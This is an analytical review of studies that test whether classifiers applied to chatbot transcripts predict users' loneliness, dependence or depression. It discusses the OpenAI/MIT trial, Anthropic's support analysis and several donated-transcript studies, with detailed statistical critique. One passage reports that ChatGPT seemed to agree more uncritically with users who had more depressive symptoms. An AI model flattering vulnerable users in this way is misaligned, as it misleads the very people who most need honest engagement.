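The four scales in the trial also leave out much of this. None has an item on whether a participant changed jobs, separated from a partner or started therapy. The problematic-use scale comes closest, with items about procrastination, lost sleep and loss of interest in other activities. But several of these items require participants to judge whether the chatbot caused the problem, which they may not know. Someone who sleeps badly after long nights of chatting, but blames stress at work, will score low. Researchers could test the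 connection themselves by asking about sleep separately.

Seeking care is hard to interpret as an outcome. A user who starts seeing a therapist may have become more distressed, or the chatbot may have persuaded them to get help they had needed for years. Researchers who count therapy sessions would also need to measure how the person was doing.

Social contact is easier to define, but people have to remember it. The Lubben scale also groups their answers into broad bands, so seeing five friends gives the same score as seeing eight. Records of actual meetings would avoid memory errors, and measuring time spent in person separately would distinguish a dinner from a text.

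Partners and close friends could report changes that the user does not see or does not want to admit. The problematic-use scale includes a question about whether people have hidden their chatbot use from family, friends or therapists, and someone who has may not be candid with a researcher either. Partners and friends have their own biases, and some may already disapprove of chatbots, but their reports would still be useful because their errors come from a different source. When one person supplies both the conversations and the questionnaire answers, a habit of complaining or hiding distress can skew both in the same way and make them agree.

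### Mood at the end of a conversation

Outcomes like these take months to collect, but a user's mood at the end of a chat is available immediately. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examined 131,484 conversations in which people sought support such as counseling, coaching or company. In conversations with at least six user messages, Claude 3.5 Haiku rated the emotional tone of the user's first three and last three messages from very negative (−1) to very positive (+1). Excluding romantic and sexual roleplay, these conversations ended slightly more positively than they began.

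The shift in score during conversations was small, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that the most common result was no change. Anthropic also notes that people may describe a problem at the start and discuss it in more neutral language later, which would raise the score whether or not they felt better. A polite thank-you at the end may also raise it. The analysis does not include users who give up in frustration after four messages.

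The ratings depend on the tone a user expresses, regardless of the subject. Under the prompt's instructions, the model should give a positive rating to a person who writes that they feel at peace when thinking about death. This fits Anthropic's aim of measuring tone, but a clinician might worry most about that user.

Even a perfect measure of mood would describe a person only at the end of one conversation. Suppose a man feels anxious every evening, talks to a chatbot and goes to bed calmer, so that all 30 of his conversations in a month end better than they began. Over the same month, he might stop calling his sister because the chatbot is easier to reach, and come to feel that he can't sleep without it. His loneliness and dependence scores would then rise, even though every conversation counted as a success. The calmer evenings might instead leave him with more energy for other people,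 but his 30 mood ratings would be the same in either case.

Anthropic does not claim to have measured lasting benefit, and says it did not study whether the conversations it analyzed might lead to emotional dependency. It could not have followed most users over time, because its sample contained on average no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any category. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants rated their mood after each daily session and answered questions about loneliness, social contact, dependence and problematic use in separate weekly surveys.

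## What the 2025 OpenAI and MIT study tested and found

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran two parallel studies. In the first, OpenAI examined ordinary use of ChatGPT and offered some users a short survey. The second was the four-week trial with questionnaires on loneliness, socialization, dependence and problematic use. The published results link classifier scores to survey answers, time spent with the chatbot and how lonely people were at the start, but they don't show whether a user's score predicted how that user fared later.

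### Heavy users who consider ChatGPT a friend

OpenAI focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk aloud with ChatGPT, because it expected speech to bring out more emotional use than typing. Phang and colleagues analyzed more than 3 million conversations and compared heavy users of this mode with a random sample of its users. The heavy users tended to have higher activation rates on all the classifiers, and more than double the rate on a few, such as the one for pet names.

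The team looked more closely at about 6,000 heavy users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. Even among them, most people triggered most classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Rates rose steeply only in the top tenth of users, where a few people exceeded 50%. Any correlation between a score and an outcome would therefore depend mostly on a few hundred of the 6,000, and a small sample might include very few of them.

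In mid-November 2024, a pop-up on ChatGPT's website invited both groups to answer 11 questions. OpenAI received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from heavy users. The team could compare scores with answers only for the roughly 400 people who had completed the survey and mostly used English. The top-level classifiers activated at higher rates for those who agreed or strongly agreed with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend". These users also expressed affection for ChatGPT, attributed human qualities to it and sought its support in a larger share of their conversations.

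This is some evidence of concurrent validity, since the survey answers came from outside the transcripts. However, the survey and the classifiers partly cover the same thing. The classifier for users who turn to the chatbot to relieve loneliness lists "referring to the chatbot as a friend" among its indicators, and the one for affectionate language gives "You're a great friend" as an example. Agreement between the survey and the classifiers may therefore show only that users say the same things in both places. Considering ChatGPT a friend is also not an outcome like loneliness, since a person with a full social life can do so.

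People also chose whether to respond, and the 400 were about 7% of the 6,000. If users with strong feelings about ChatGPT, positive or negative, were more likely to answer, the contrast would look larger than it is among heavy users generally. But the design could also have weakened the link, because the classifiers covered only voice conversations, while the survey questions were about ChatGPT as a whole. Someone who confided in it only by typing could agree with the statement and still have a score of zero.

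Phang and colleagues present these results as bar charts and give no correlation coefficient, so the strength of the link is unknown. A coefficient based on 400 people would still be fairly imprecise. For example, an observed correlation of 0.2 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.10 to 0.29.

One survey question came closer to measuring an outcome. Users reported whether using ChatGPT had increased or decreased their desire to interact with other people. But a person may want company and not have it, and users had to judge the chatbot's effect themselves, as they did for some of the problematic-use items.

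### Most trends were flat or falling

OpenAI followed the heavy users over three months. About half of them had at least 14 days of use, and for most of these users, daily activation rates trended flat or downward. Rates rose for a small group.

These trends are evidence against the idea that heavy users generally become increasingly emotional with the chatbot. They are weaker evidence about individual users, because a trend line through a few noisy days can slope either way by chance. If a user had two conversations a day, each with a constant 10% chance of setting off a classifier, the fitted line would typically rise or fall by about 18 percentage points over 14 consecutive days, and by about 8 points over 90 days. Some of the users whose rates seemed to rise or fall were therefore probably stable.

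OpenAI began tracking people only after they had become heavy users, so the analysis would miss any earlier increase. The team surveyed users only once, so it couldn't compare changes in the scores with changes in the answers. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the information to tell whether a rising trend came from the chatbot's behavior or from events in the user's life.

### How the trial worked

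The team recruited 2,539 people for the trial, and 981 completed it. Each person received a ChatGPT account to use for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine conditions, each pairing one of three chatbot versions with one of three kinds of daily task.

One of the three versions was text only. The other two used Advanced Voice Mode with an added instruction to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" in the engaging version and "formal, composed, and efficient" in the neutral one. Participants with personal tasks received prompts such as "Help me reflect on my most treasured memory." Those with non-personal tasks received prompts on practical topics such as budgeting, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. Each condition had an average of 109 people.

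Participants held 31,857 conversations, or about 32 each, which is enough to calculate a usable activation rate for each participant. However, that rate partly reflects the researchers' instructions. Classifiers for both the users' and the chatbot's messages activated more often among participants assigned personal tasks, as expected given that the prompts asked about emotional subjects. Someone in that group could have a high score without having chosen to confide in a chatbot. The scores of participants with no assigned topic are probably closer to what a company would see in ordinary use.

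The people who finished may also differ from those who began. To count as finishing, participants had to complete all the main surveys, miss no more than three daily surveys in a row and hold at least 10 conversations in their assigned mode. They received $100 for completing the study. The 61% who did not finish could have left for different reasons in different conditions, which would undo some of the balance created by random assignment. For example, if lonely people found the neutral voice cold and quit, the remaining users of that voice would look less lonely than users of the engaging voice.

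The researchers registered their main questions in advance, and these were about the effects of the chatbot versions and the tasks, not the validity of the classifiers. The comparisons between classifier scores and questionnaires are exploratory. They may still be correct, but the team could choose which patterns to present after seeing the data.

### Scores rose with use and with starting loneliness

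Phang and colleagues sorted participants into ten equal groups by total time with the chatbot. Groups with more time tended to have higher activation rates. The groups with the most time also had statistically significant falls in socialization and rises in dependence and problematic use.

Classifier activation rate and dependence can both rise with usage and still be only weakly related, so this pattern doesn't show that the classifiers detect growing dependence. If each correlates with minutes of use at 0.3 and they have no other connection, their correlation with each other will be only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and it will be zero among people with the same minutes of use.

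Averages for ten groups also make weak relationships look strong. If minutes and dependence follow bell curves and correlate at 0.2, the top group will average about 0.7 standard deviations more dependence than the bottom one. With 98 people in each group, the averages will rise fairly clearly across the chart, even though minutes account for only 4% of the variance in dependence and many people in the top group are less dependent than many in the bottom group.

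The team also compared activation rates with questionnaires participants filled in at the start. Lonelier participants were more likely to show affective cues, and more sociable participants were less likely to. The rates therefore seem to carry some information about how lonely people already were, but this comparison doesn't show whether people with high rates become lonelier.

Phang and colleagues did not find a similar pattern for dependence or problematic use at the start of the study. This is surprising, since two of the five top-level classifiers are designed to detect signs of these problems. Most participants scored near the minimum on both questionnaires, so any relationship would have been hard to see. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same questionnaires registered increases among the heaviest users. The cues the classifiers detect may have more to do with loneliness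 or with how much people talk than with dependence, despite the classifiers' names.

### Minutes of use as the baseline

In the trial, total time with the chatbot correlated with the change in socialization at r = −0.217 (95% confidence interval about −0.28 to −0.16), meaning that people who used it more tended to lose more social contact over the four weeks. Time accounts for only about 4.7% of the variance in that change, but a company can measure it without reading anyone's conversations, so a classifier is worth using only if adding it predicts the change better than time alone does.

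Differences in starting social contact explain little of this correlation. Participants who started with less social contact used the chatbot only slightly more (r = −0.09), and longer use still predicted lower final socialization after Fang and colleagues controlled for the starting level. But the correlation doesn't show that chatting reduced social contact. For example, a participant whose closest friend moved away in the second week might socialize less and use ChatGPT more as a result. The minutes of use were also measured over the same four weeks as the change in socialization, so even this baseline is not a true forecast.

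A classifier's score will often carry the same information as minutes of use. Phang and colleagues found that total time predicted emotional engagement with the chatbot better than any other factor they examined. If an activation rate correlates with minutes at 0.4 and has no independent link to socialization, it will still correlate with the change in socialization at 0.4 × −0.217, or about −0.09. That correlation is statistically significant in a sample of 981 people, so a researcher who left minutes out of the analysis could easily report that the classifier predicts social withdrawal.

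Now suppose the activation rate does have some information of its own, and its correlation with the change is −0.15. Its standardized coefficient, with minutes in the regression, would be

β = (−0.15 − 0.4 × −0.217) / (1 − 0.4²) ≈ −0.08.

Adding the classifier would raise the explained variance from 4.7% to 5.2%. That increase of half a percentage point might interest a scientist studying what kind of use matters, but it would hardly help a company decide which users to contact.

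### The regression that neither paper reports

The trial collected nearly all the data needed to test the classifiers directly. For each of 981 people, the researchers had starting scores, final scores, minutes of use and labelled conversations. They could have used a regression to predict each person's final loneliness from their classifier activation rate, holding constant their starting loneliness, minutes of use and assigned condition. Neither paper reports such a regression in its main text, and the regression tables in Fang and colleagues' appendices don't use classifier scores as predictors.

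The published comparisons, and the one that would have tested prediction, are as follows.

| What the researchers compared | People | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation rate and considering ChatGPT a friend | About 400 | Same period | Higher rates among those who agreed |
| Activation rate and minutes of use | 981 | Same four weeks | Higher rates with more use |
| Activation rate and starting loneliness | 981 | Loneliness came first | Higher rates among lonelier people |
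| Activation rate and starting dependence or problematic use | 981 | Questionnaire after week 1 | No similar pattern |
| Minutes of use and change in socialization | 981 | Same four weeks | r = −0.217 |
| Activation rate and a later outcome for the same person | 981 available | Outcome would come last | Not reported |

The missing result is not evidence for or against the classifiers, since the researchers may have been more interested in the effects of voice and conversation topic. The released code is not enough to run the regression. OpenAI's *Classifiers for "Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being in ChatGPT"* (2025) takes up about 20 kilobytes, far too little to contain the trial's conversations. Anyone running the regression would also need the participants' classifier scores or transcripts, matched to their questionnaires.

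Phang and colleagues write that their results provide evidence that affective cues "can be useful empirical signals for user well-being outcomes". They base this on the platform survey, in which cues were associated with seeing ChatGPT as humanlike and with expecting to be upset if it changed. Those are attitudes to the chatbot, and evidence is still needed to link them to wellbeing. The researchers also say that their findings do not clearly connect specific features of conversations with the harms that others fear from humanlike chatbots. They leave for future work the question of whether metrics based on individual conversations can be correlated with longer-term effects on users.

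The classifiers seem useful for deciding what to investigate. The study used them to find that emotional use is concentrated in a small group, which a survey of average users might have missed. It offers much less support for using them to judge whether an individual is doing badly, and none for treating a lower score as proof that a user is better off.

### Empathetic replies and the text-versus-voice result

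Two of the trial's results seem to count against inferring users' wellbeing from transcripts. First, Fang and colleagues found that 47% of the text chatbot's replies were rated as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral voice. Yet in the March 2025 version of their paper, text users ended the trial more dependent than users of either voice, once the analysis controlled for minutes of use. They were also lonelier and reported more problematic use.

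Empathy scores did not consistently identify the better chatbot. The most empathetic version had the most dependent users, so a developer who treated empathy as a sign of healthy conversation would have favored the wrong version. However, the results for the two voices don't fit well with the theory that empathy breeds dependence. Heavy users of the neutral voice, which was by far the least empathetic version, had less social contact and more problematic use than heavy users of text.

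Participants given personal tasks had the most emotional conversations. In the March 2025 analysis, they ended less dependent than those who chose their own topics, though slightly lonelier. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations, which contained little emotion, were associated with more dependence. Someone who asks ChatGPT about every meal, email and purchase may come to feel unable to manage without it, yet never trigger a classifier that detects affection. This is a plausible reason emotional cues could miss some kinds of dependence, but the trial did not test it.

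The evidence for both results has since weakened. In a revised account of the same trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. People who voluntarily used the chatbot more still had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Those who trusted the chatbot more or felt more socially attracted to it also showed more dependence and problematic use.

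One regression in the March version seems to have counted each participant about five times, which may help explain the change. Its table lists 981 participants but 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of data points minus the number of coefficients. Five rows per participant would make 4,905, and subtracting nine coefficients gives 4,896. If each person's five rows were nearly identical, the standard errors would be too small by a factor of about √5, or 2.2, and a result reported as three standard errors from zero would be only about 1.3 from zero. The same version also included a mixed model, which can account for repeated measurements of the same person, and it showed no significant effect of text versus voice.

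The correlation of −0.217 between minutes and socialization is about seven standard errors from zero, even with only one data point for each of the 981 people.

### Why holding minutes constant can mislead

Even with correct standard errors, the original comparison of text and voice would be hard to interpret, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot version but not how long people used it beyond the daily minimum. The assigned version seems to have affected use, since the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic.

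Suppose the engaging voice leads people to talk for three more minutes a day, and each extra daily minute lowers their socialization score by 0.03 points. The voice then lowers their scores by 0.09 points. An analyst who compares people with equal minutes will find no difference, because in this example the voice lowers scores only by adding minutes. That comparison captures only the effects the voice has apart from added time. A company choosing between two chatbots would usually want the total effect.

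The adjustment can also create a difference that isn't real. Perhaps the engaging voice is pleasant enough that ordinary users talk to it for 20 minutes a day, while only people already inclined to become attached will type for that long. Among users who reached 20 minutes, the typists would then be more inclined to attachment than the speakers, and text would appear to cause dependence even if it had no effect.

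The recorded minutes may also underestimate text use, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't time typed conversations directly, so they estimated time in the same way for all versions. If the next message came within a minute, they counted the gap between the two. Otherwise they counted 15 seconds. A participant who spent three minutes reading and typing before each of 10 messages would have used ChatGPT for about 30 minutes, but could be recorded as using it for two and a half. People speaking usually exchange messages faster, so the method would miss less of their time.

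That error would make text look worse relative to voice. Suppose typed conversations last twice as long as estimated, voice estimates are accurate, and dependence rises by 0.02 points for each minute of daily use in both. If a typist and a speaker are each estimated to spend five minutes a day, the typist actually spends ten and will be 0.1 points more dependent on average. A regression that holds estimated minutes constant will wrongly attribute that difference to text.

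Measuring dependence for the first time after week 1 causes a different distortion. In a hypothetical example, the average person would have scored 1.3 before the trial. With voice, dependence rises to 1.6 in the first week and stays there, while with text it reaches 1.4 after a week and 1.6 by the end. Both groups finish at the same level, but the analysis treats the week-1 score as the starting point. If each point at week 1 predicts 0.7 points at the end, text users will seem to have finished 0.14 points worse than voice users, only because voice users became dependent sooner.

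The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Participants became less lonely and socialized less over the four weeks, but the season, the attention of researchers or the repeated questionnaires could have caused either change. Random assignment still supports comparisons between versions of ChatGPT, but not conclusions about whether any version left people better or worse off than using no chatbot.

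### What changed when the chatbot changed

The researchers randomly varied the chatbot and the conversation topics, which measurably changed the conversations but had no detectable effect on users' outcomes. This is the study's closest test of whether changing a classifier's score also changes an outcome.

Each version of the chatbot had about 327 users. Given how closely final dependence followed earlier dependence, a comparison of two versions would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.11 points on the five-point scale, or 0.15 standard deviations. The trial could easily have missed smaller effects, and many effects of chatting for a few minutes a day are probably that small. Phang and colleagues also warn that 28 days may be too short for meaningful change, and that assigning topics and voices may have reduced emotional use, which is mostly voluntary.

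Text and voice chatbots also differ in more than their wording. A voice chatbot has a tone, a pace and an apparent gender, and people can use it while cooking or lying in bed. If one version had produced more dependence, the study could not have shown whether the empathetic phrases in its replies were responsible. Some participants assigned to voice could also type, which made the comparison less clear.

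Comparing voice and text users without random assignment can be misleading. In an early sample of 398,707 conversations from ordinary ChatGPT use, most classifiers were 3 to 10 times as active in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, the classifiers for the chatbot's messages were more active in text than in either voice mode. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice. From the early sample alone, an analyst could have inferred that voice makes people emotional.

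The two voices make a better comparison because they used the same technology and differed mainly in a short instruction about personality. The engaging voice showed more affective cues than the neutral one. The participants' messages did not show the same difference, so the warmer chatbot did not clearly make people more emotional. A developer who scored only the chatbot's messages would have seen a large improvement or deterioration, depending on whether they counted warmth as good or bad. The participants' own messages and questionnaire answers showed no clear sign of either.

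## Studies that link donated transcripts to users' questionnaires

The papers on the OpenAI and MIT trial don't report whether classifier scores predicted how participants later fared. Researchers outside AI companies can collect similar data by asking people to donate their chat histories and fill in a questionnaire. Two such studies have found modest links between transcript labels and wellbeing. Both measured wellbeing only once, so they can't show whether the labels predict a change in it.

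### Depression scores and 187,093 conversations

The largest of these studies, *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026), comes from the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers recruited 766 regular ChatGPT users in the US, the UK and Canada through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A typical participant donated about 105 conversations over 13 months. Participants also completed the PHQ-8, an eight-item questionnaire about symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Of the participants, 195 (25%) scored 10 or more, which indicates at least moderate symptoms.

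GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled each conversation using its title and up to 2,400 characters of the user's messages. The researchers then calculated the share of each person's conversations that received each label (the same measure as an activation rate) and compared the two groups.

| Average per person | PHQ-8 below 10 | PHQ-8 of 10 or more | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations showing loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% | 0.38 |
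| Conversations showing sustained self-blame or hopelessness | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.45 |
| Conversations seeking emotional support | 5.3% | 11.3% | 0.46 |
| Conversations between 11 pm and 5 am | 9.7% | 14.2% | 0.36 |
| Health replies that recommend a professional | 16.0% | 16.9% | 0.05 |

The support-seeking figures come from a subset that contains every conversation about health or mental health and an equal number of others picked at random, so they overstate how often people seek support in ordinary use. In the randomly picked conversations, the shares were only 0.6% and 1.6%.

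The loneliness label separated the groups about as well as the time of day did, and a company can record the time without having a model read the conversations. Late-night use and the self-blame label also overlap somewhat with the questionnaire. The PHQ-8 asks about trouble sleeping, which could explain some of the late-night use, and about feeling bad about oneself, which is close to what the self-blame label detects.

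Heavier use does not seem to explain the loneliness result. When Sehgal and colleagues adjusted for factors such as age, gender and number of conversations, the gap between the groups fell only from 1.4 to 1.2 percentage points. They don't report whether the label adds predictive value once the model includes late-night use.

They also describe the labels as exploratory and unvalidated, which matters a lot when the rates are this low. In a history of 100 conversations, 0.8% and 2.2% are about one and two lonely conversations, so a single false positive could move someone from one group's average to roughly the other's.

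The labels that differed most between the groups describe the problems users brought to ChatGPT. Labels for ChatGPT's own behavior, which is the part a developer can change, mostly did not differ. ChatGPT seemed to agree more uncritically with people who had more symptoms (d = 0.29), but the difference was no longer detectable after adjustment for topic, model version and other factors.

### Why a clear group difference predicts so little

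A difference of d = 0.38 between groups converts to a correlation with

r = d / √(d² + 1/(pq)),

where p and q are the shares of people in the two groups. With 25% and 75%, r is about 0.16, so the loneliness label accounts for less than 3% of the variance in who scores 10 or more. Splitting people at 10 also discards information, since it treats a score of 9 the same as a score of 0. If symptoms followed a bell curve, the correlation with the full score would be about 0.22.

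The group difference is nevertheless clear, because averages over hundreds of people are precise. The standard error of d is about 0.08, so the d of 0.38 is more than four standard errors from zero. Recruiting ten times as many people would make the averages more precise but would not reduce the overlap between the two groups.

If loneliness rates followed a bell curve within each group and a company flagged the quarter of users with the highest rates, about 35% of the flagged users would have a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more, compared with 25% of all users. Nearly two-thirds of the flagged users would be false positives, with scores below 10.

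Sehgal and colleagues' own best model predicted about as well, with an AUROC of 0.591. At its default threshold, 34.1% of the people it flagged had a score of 10 or more, and it flagged 48.7% of all the people with such scores. Applied to all 766 people, it would flag about 279, of whom about 95 would have a score of 10 or more, and it would miss about 100 others with such scores. The researchers conclude that this is too weak for screening.

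The model behind this result used counts of word categories in users' messages, such as pronouns and words about anxiety. It did not use the labels from GPT-4o-mini, so the result is not a test of conversation classifiers. The loneliness label alone would have an AUROC of about 0.61 if its rates followed bell curves, and several labels together might do better, but the paper reports no predictor built from them. The AUROC of 0.591 came from the best of nine combinations of text and word features, so it is probably slightly too high.

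### Earlier conversations are not enough for a forecast

Most of the donated conversations took place before the questionnaire, but the researchers had no depression score from before the conversations began. The label may therefore have only detected depression that was already there, rather than predicted later depression.

The researchers repeated their comparisons using only recent conversations. For the loneliness label, d was 0.41 for the 90 days before the survey, 0.36 for 60 days, 0.27 for 30 days and 0.32 for 14 days. The questionnaire covers two weeks, but conversations from those weeks were no more closely related to its score than the whole history was.

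The label may mostly detect lasting tendencies, but it could also be quite sensitive to someone's current state and look insensitive because the data are so sparse. People had a median of only seven conversations in the final 14 days, which makes individual rates very noisy. The raw gap between the groups was widest in that window, at 0.9% against 3.2%, but d was smaller because individual rates varied much more.

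### Companionship on Character.AI

On Character.AI, people chat with invented characters, many of them made by other users. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used it. Of these, 237 also donated a total of 4,664 chat sessions, averaging about 100 messages each. The researchers measured wellbeing by averaging the answers to six questions, covering life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, social support and belonging.

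Llama 3-70B, which the researchers ran on their own machines, summarized each session, and GPT-4o then decided from the summary whether the session involved companionship. Each person's score was the share of their sessions with that label. Three people checked a sample and, on average, agreed with 97% of the summaries and 93% of the classifications. However, they were judging whether the models' answers were accurate, and people may accept an answer they would not have given themselves. A summary can also leave out a brief remark that matters, such as a user mentioning that they have stopped seeing their friends.

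People with a higher share of companionship sessions reported lower wellbeing, with a coefficient of −0.27 (95% confidence interval −0.46 to −0.09) after adjustment for how intensively they used chatbots. Zhang and colleagues call their coefficients standardized, but the regression's intercept of 3.66 suggests that wellbeing stayed in its original units. If so, wellbeing was 0.27 points lower for each standard deviation increase in the companionship score. The widths of the confidence intervals suggest that wellbeing had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which would make the standardized coefficient about −0.2.

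The researchers also asked people their main reason for using chatbots. Those who named companionship scored 0.48 points lower than the rest. Since 11.8% of people gave this answer, the difference amounts to about 0.16 points per standard deviation, which is inside the confidence interval for the transcript score. The study therefore gives no clear evidence that reading transcripts works better than asking this one question.

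Among people who mainly wanted companionship, those more willing to confide in chatbots had lower wellbeing (interaction coefficient −0.38, 95% confidence interval −0.63 to −0.14). However, both the desire for companionship and the willingness to confide were measured by the survey. Llama also labelled how much people disclosed in each message, but the researchers used those labels to describe what people talked about, not to predict wellbeing. When they tried to combine disclosure with the transcript measure of companionship, the statistical model did not produce a stable result.

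Roleplay makes these transcripts harder to interpret. Romantic roleplay appeared in 68% of sessions, and users may not share the feelings of the characters they play. Phang and colleagues told their classifiers to disregard fiction that users wanted help writing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companionship can be part of a story, but they still count it as companionship. If many of the flagged sessions are fiction, the link between real companionship and wellbeing could be stronger than −0.2, or the label could reflect something else about people who enjoy romantic stories.

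### Who donates their conversations

People who share their private chats with researchers are unlikely to be typical users. Zhang and colleagues offered $20 for a chat history, on top of $4 for the survey, and about one in five people accepted. Donors tended to have lower wellbeing, be more willing to confide in chatbots, have used the platform for longer and be single. According to the paper's regression, they also used chatbots less intensively, but Zhang and colleagues write the opposite in the text.

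Selection like this can create a correlation that does not exist among users as a whole. Suppose 200 people confide freely in chatbots and 200 don't, and half of each group are doing well in life and half badly. Among the open people, 40% of those doing well donate their transcripts, and so do 40% of those doing badly. Among the guarded people, 10% of those doing well donate and 30% of those doing badly. The donors would then include 40 open people doing well and 40 doing badly, and 10 guarded people doing well and 30 doing badly. A researcher would find that 50% of open donors and 25% of guarded donors are doing well, and might conclude that confiding in chatbots is good for people.

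Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman selection model to correct for selective donation. The method first models who donates, then estimates how strongly the unmeasured reasons for donating are related to wellbeing and adjusts the wellbeing regression accordingly. It works best when researchers know of something that affects donation but not wellbeing. For example, they could randomly offer some people $10 to donate and others $30.

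Zhang and colleagues modelled donation using gender, age, relationship status and length of use, all of which also appear in the wellbeing regression. Because no variable appears only in the donation model, the correction depends heavily on assumptions about the shape of the distributions, which can't be confirmed from the data. The donation model also left out willingness to confide and intensity of use, even though both predicted who donated. The adjusted coefficient of −0.27 could still be about right, but the adjustment gives little reason to trust it.

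Donors can also choose what to share. Character.AI users could pick conversations and remove sensitive passages before uploading them. If people held back their most intimate sessions, the heaviest companionship users could get some of the lowest scores.

Researchers' entry rules narrow the sample further. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 donors who each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Rules like this ensure there is enough data to calculate a reliable rate, but they exclude light users and people who tried a chatbot during a bad month and then stopped.

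### The mental-health chatbot Ash

A company that runs a chatbot can avoid some of these problems by putting questionnaires in its app, as Slingshot AI does with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,284 new users. They answered one question each about life satisfaction, relationships, sleep and how often they left home, once near the start and again four weeks later. All four measures improved slightly, with d between 0.14 and 0.26.

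The researchers counted active days, sessions, minutes and messages, but did not examine what anyone said to Ash. They tested whether each count predicted users' final answers after adjusting for their first ones. Active days, sessions and minutes did, but each explained only 0.6% to 1.2% of the variance that the first answer left unexplained. The number of messages did not significantly predict any of the four outcomes.

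This is a rough baseline that a conversation classifier would have to improve on. The result also differs in direction from that of the OpenAI and MIT trial, in which people who used ChatGPT more tended to lose social contact. Heavy use may mean different things in different products or among different people. If so, a classifier that partly measures heavy use could predict good outcomes for Ash users and bad ones for ChatGPT users.

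The study had no control group, and it included only people who were still answering questions in the app after four weeks, so it missed anyone who felt worse and deleted Ash before then. Two of the four authors work for Slingshot AI, a third received a stipend from it for this research, and the fourth discloses compensation or funding from several organizations, including Slingshot and OpenAI. The paper suggests that encouraging users to return regularly may help them. The company also has a commercial reason to want users to return, and the study can't show whether regular use helped people or whether people who were improving found it easier to keep going.

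An earlier Ash study, *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), did label conversations. It followed 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety for up to a year, and 286 of them let the researchers code their transcripts. A model identified which therapeutic techniques Ash used, such as helping a user reconsider a negative thought. In a check of 55 cases, a majority of clinicians agreed with 41 of the model's 44 positive labels and all 11 negative ones.

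Hull and colleagues then tested whether depression scores predicted the content of later conversations, which is the reverse of what a validation study needs to test. A depression score one standard deviation higher predicted a larger share of clinical content in the next two weeks of conversation (β = 0.26), even though Ash had no access to the questionnaires. This is evidence that symptoms shape later conversations. That effect alone could produce a correlation between clinical content and later depression.

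The team had repeated measures of transcripts and symptoms, including loneliness, so it could probably test whether labels predict later changes in symptoms. It leaves the effect of these techniques on outcomes to future work. Even if the team ran that test, a study of 286 people would often fail to detect a correlation below about 0.17, roughly the size of the loneliness result for ChatGPT.

### No direct test has turned up

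Searches of the preprint server arXiv up to early December 2026 found no study that uses labels from earlier transcripts to predict later changes in loneliness or dependence, and no reanalysis of the OpenAI and MIT trial that does so. The searches did not cover medical databases or the wider web, so one may exist elsewhere.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year but measured their chatbot use with surveys rather than transcripts. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk for four weeks to chatbots designed to encourage a relationship to varying degrees. Comparing those groups tests the effect of the chatbot's assigned style but does not validate a score calculated from each person's conversations.

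*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) looked for harm directly in the chats, applying 28 codes to 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. Because all 19 reported harm, the study can't show how often the same codes appear in the chats of users who weren't harmed.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), Nguyen, Li and colleagues coded donated Replika and Character.AI conversations from 110 adults, after removing transcripts that were only roleplay. They found signs of emotional overreliance in 63.2% of conversations and signs of harm in 10.5%. But they identified both from the same transcripts, so the comparison includes no outcome from outside the chat. Their definition of harm also includes negative emotions. One of the 12 people with signs of harm had turned to a chatbot after learning that his wife had cheated on him, and his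 distress probably came more from her affair than from the chatbot.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could detect 14 overreliance behaviors. The models detected 12 acceptably under at least one setup. They missed every example of the other two, compulsively returning to the chatbot and feeling no need to talk to other people, although there were few examples. These two behaviors are among the closest to dependence and social withdrawal, and the researchers suggest that usage records and self-reports may capture them better than text. They call for studies that follow people over time to test whether recurring patterns of overreliance predict later harm.

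The table lists the closest available evidence, including the Phang and colleagues survey of ChatGPT users.

| Study | Linked users | Score | Outcome | Timing | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | 766 | Share of conversations showing loneliness | PHQ-8 of 10 or more | Conversations mostly first, no starting PHQ-8 | d = 0.38 (r ≈ 0.16) |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Up to 766 | Share seeking support, in a health-heavy subset | PHQ-8 of 10 or more | Conversations mostly first, no starting PHQ-8 | d = 0.46 (r ≈ 0.20) |
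| Sehgal and colleagues | Up to 766 | Word categories in users' messages | PHQ-8 of 10 or more | Conversations mostly first, no starting PHQ-8 | AUROC 0.591 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 237 | Share of sessions involving companionship | Six-question wellbeing average | Sessions first, no starting wellbeing | −0.27 points per standard deviation |
| Phang and colleagues | About 400, out of 4,076 survey responses | Activation rates | Considering ChatGPT a friend | Same period | No coefficient given |
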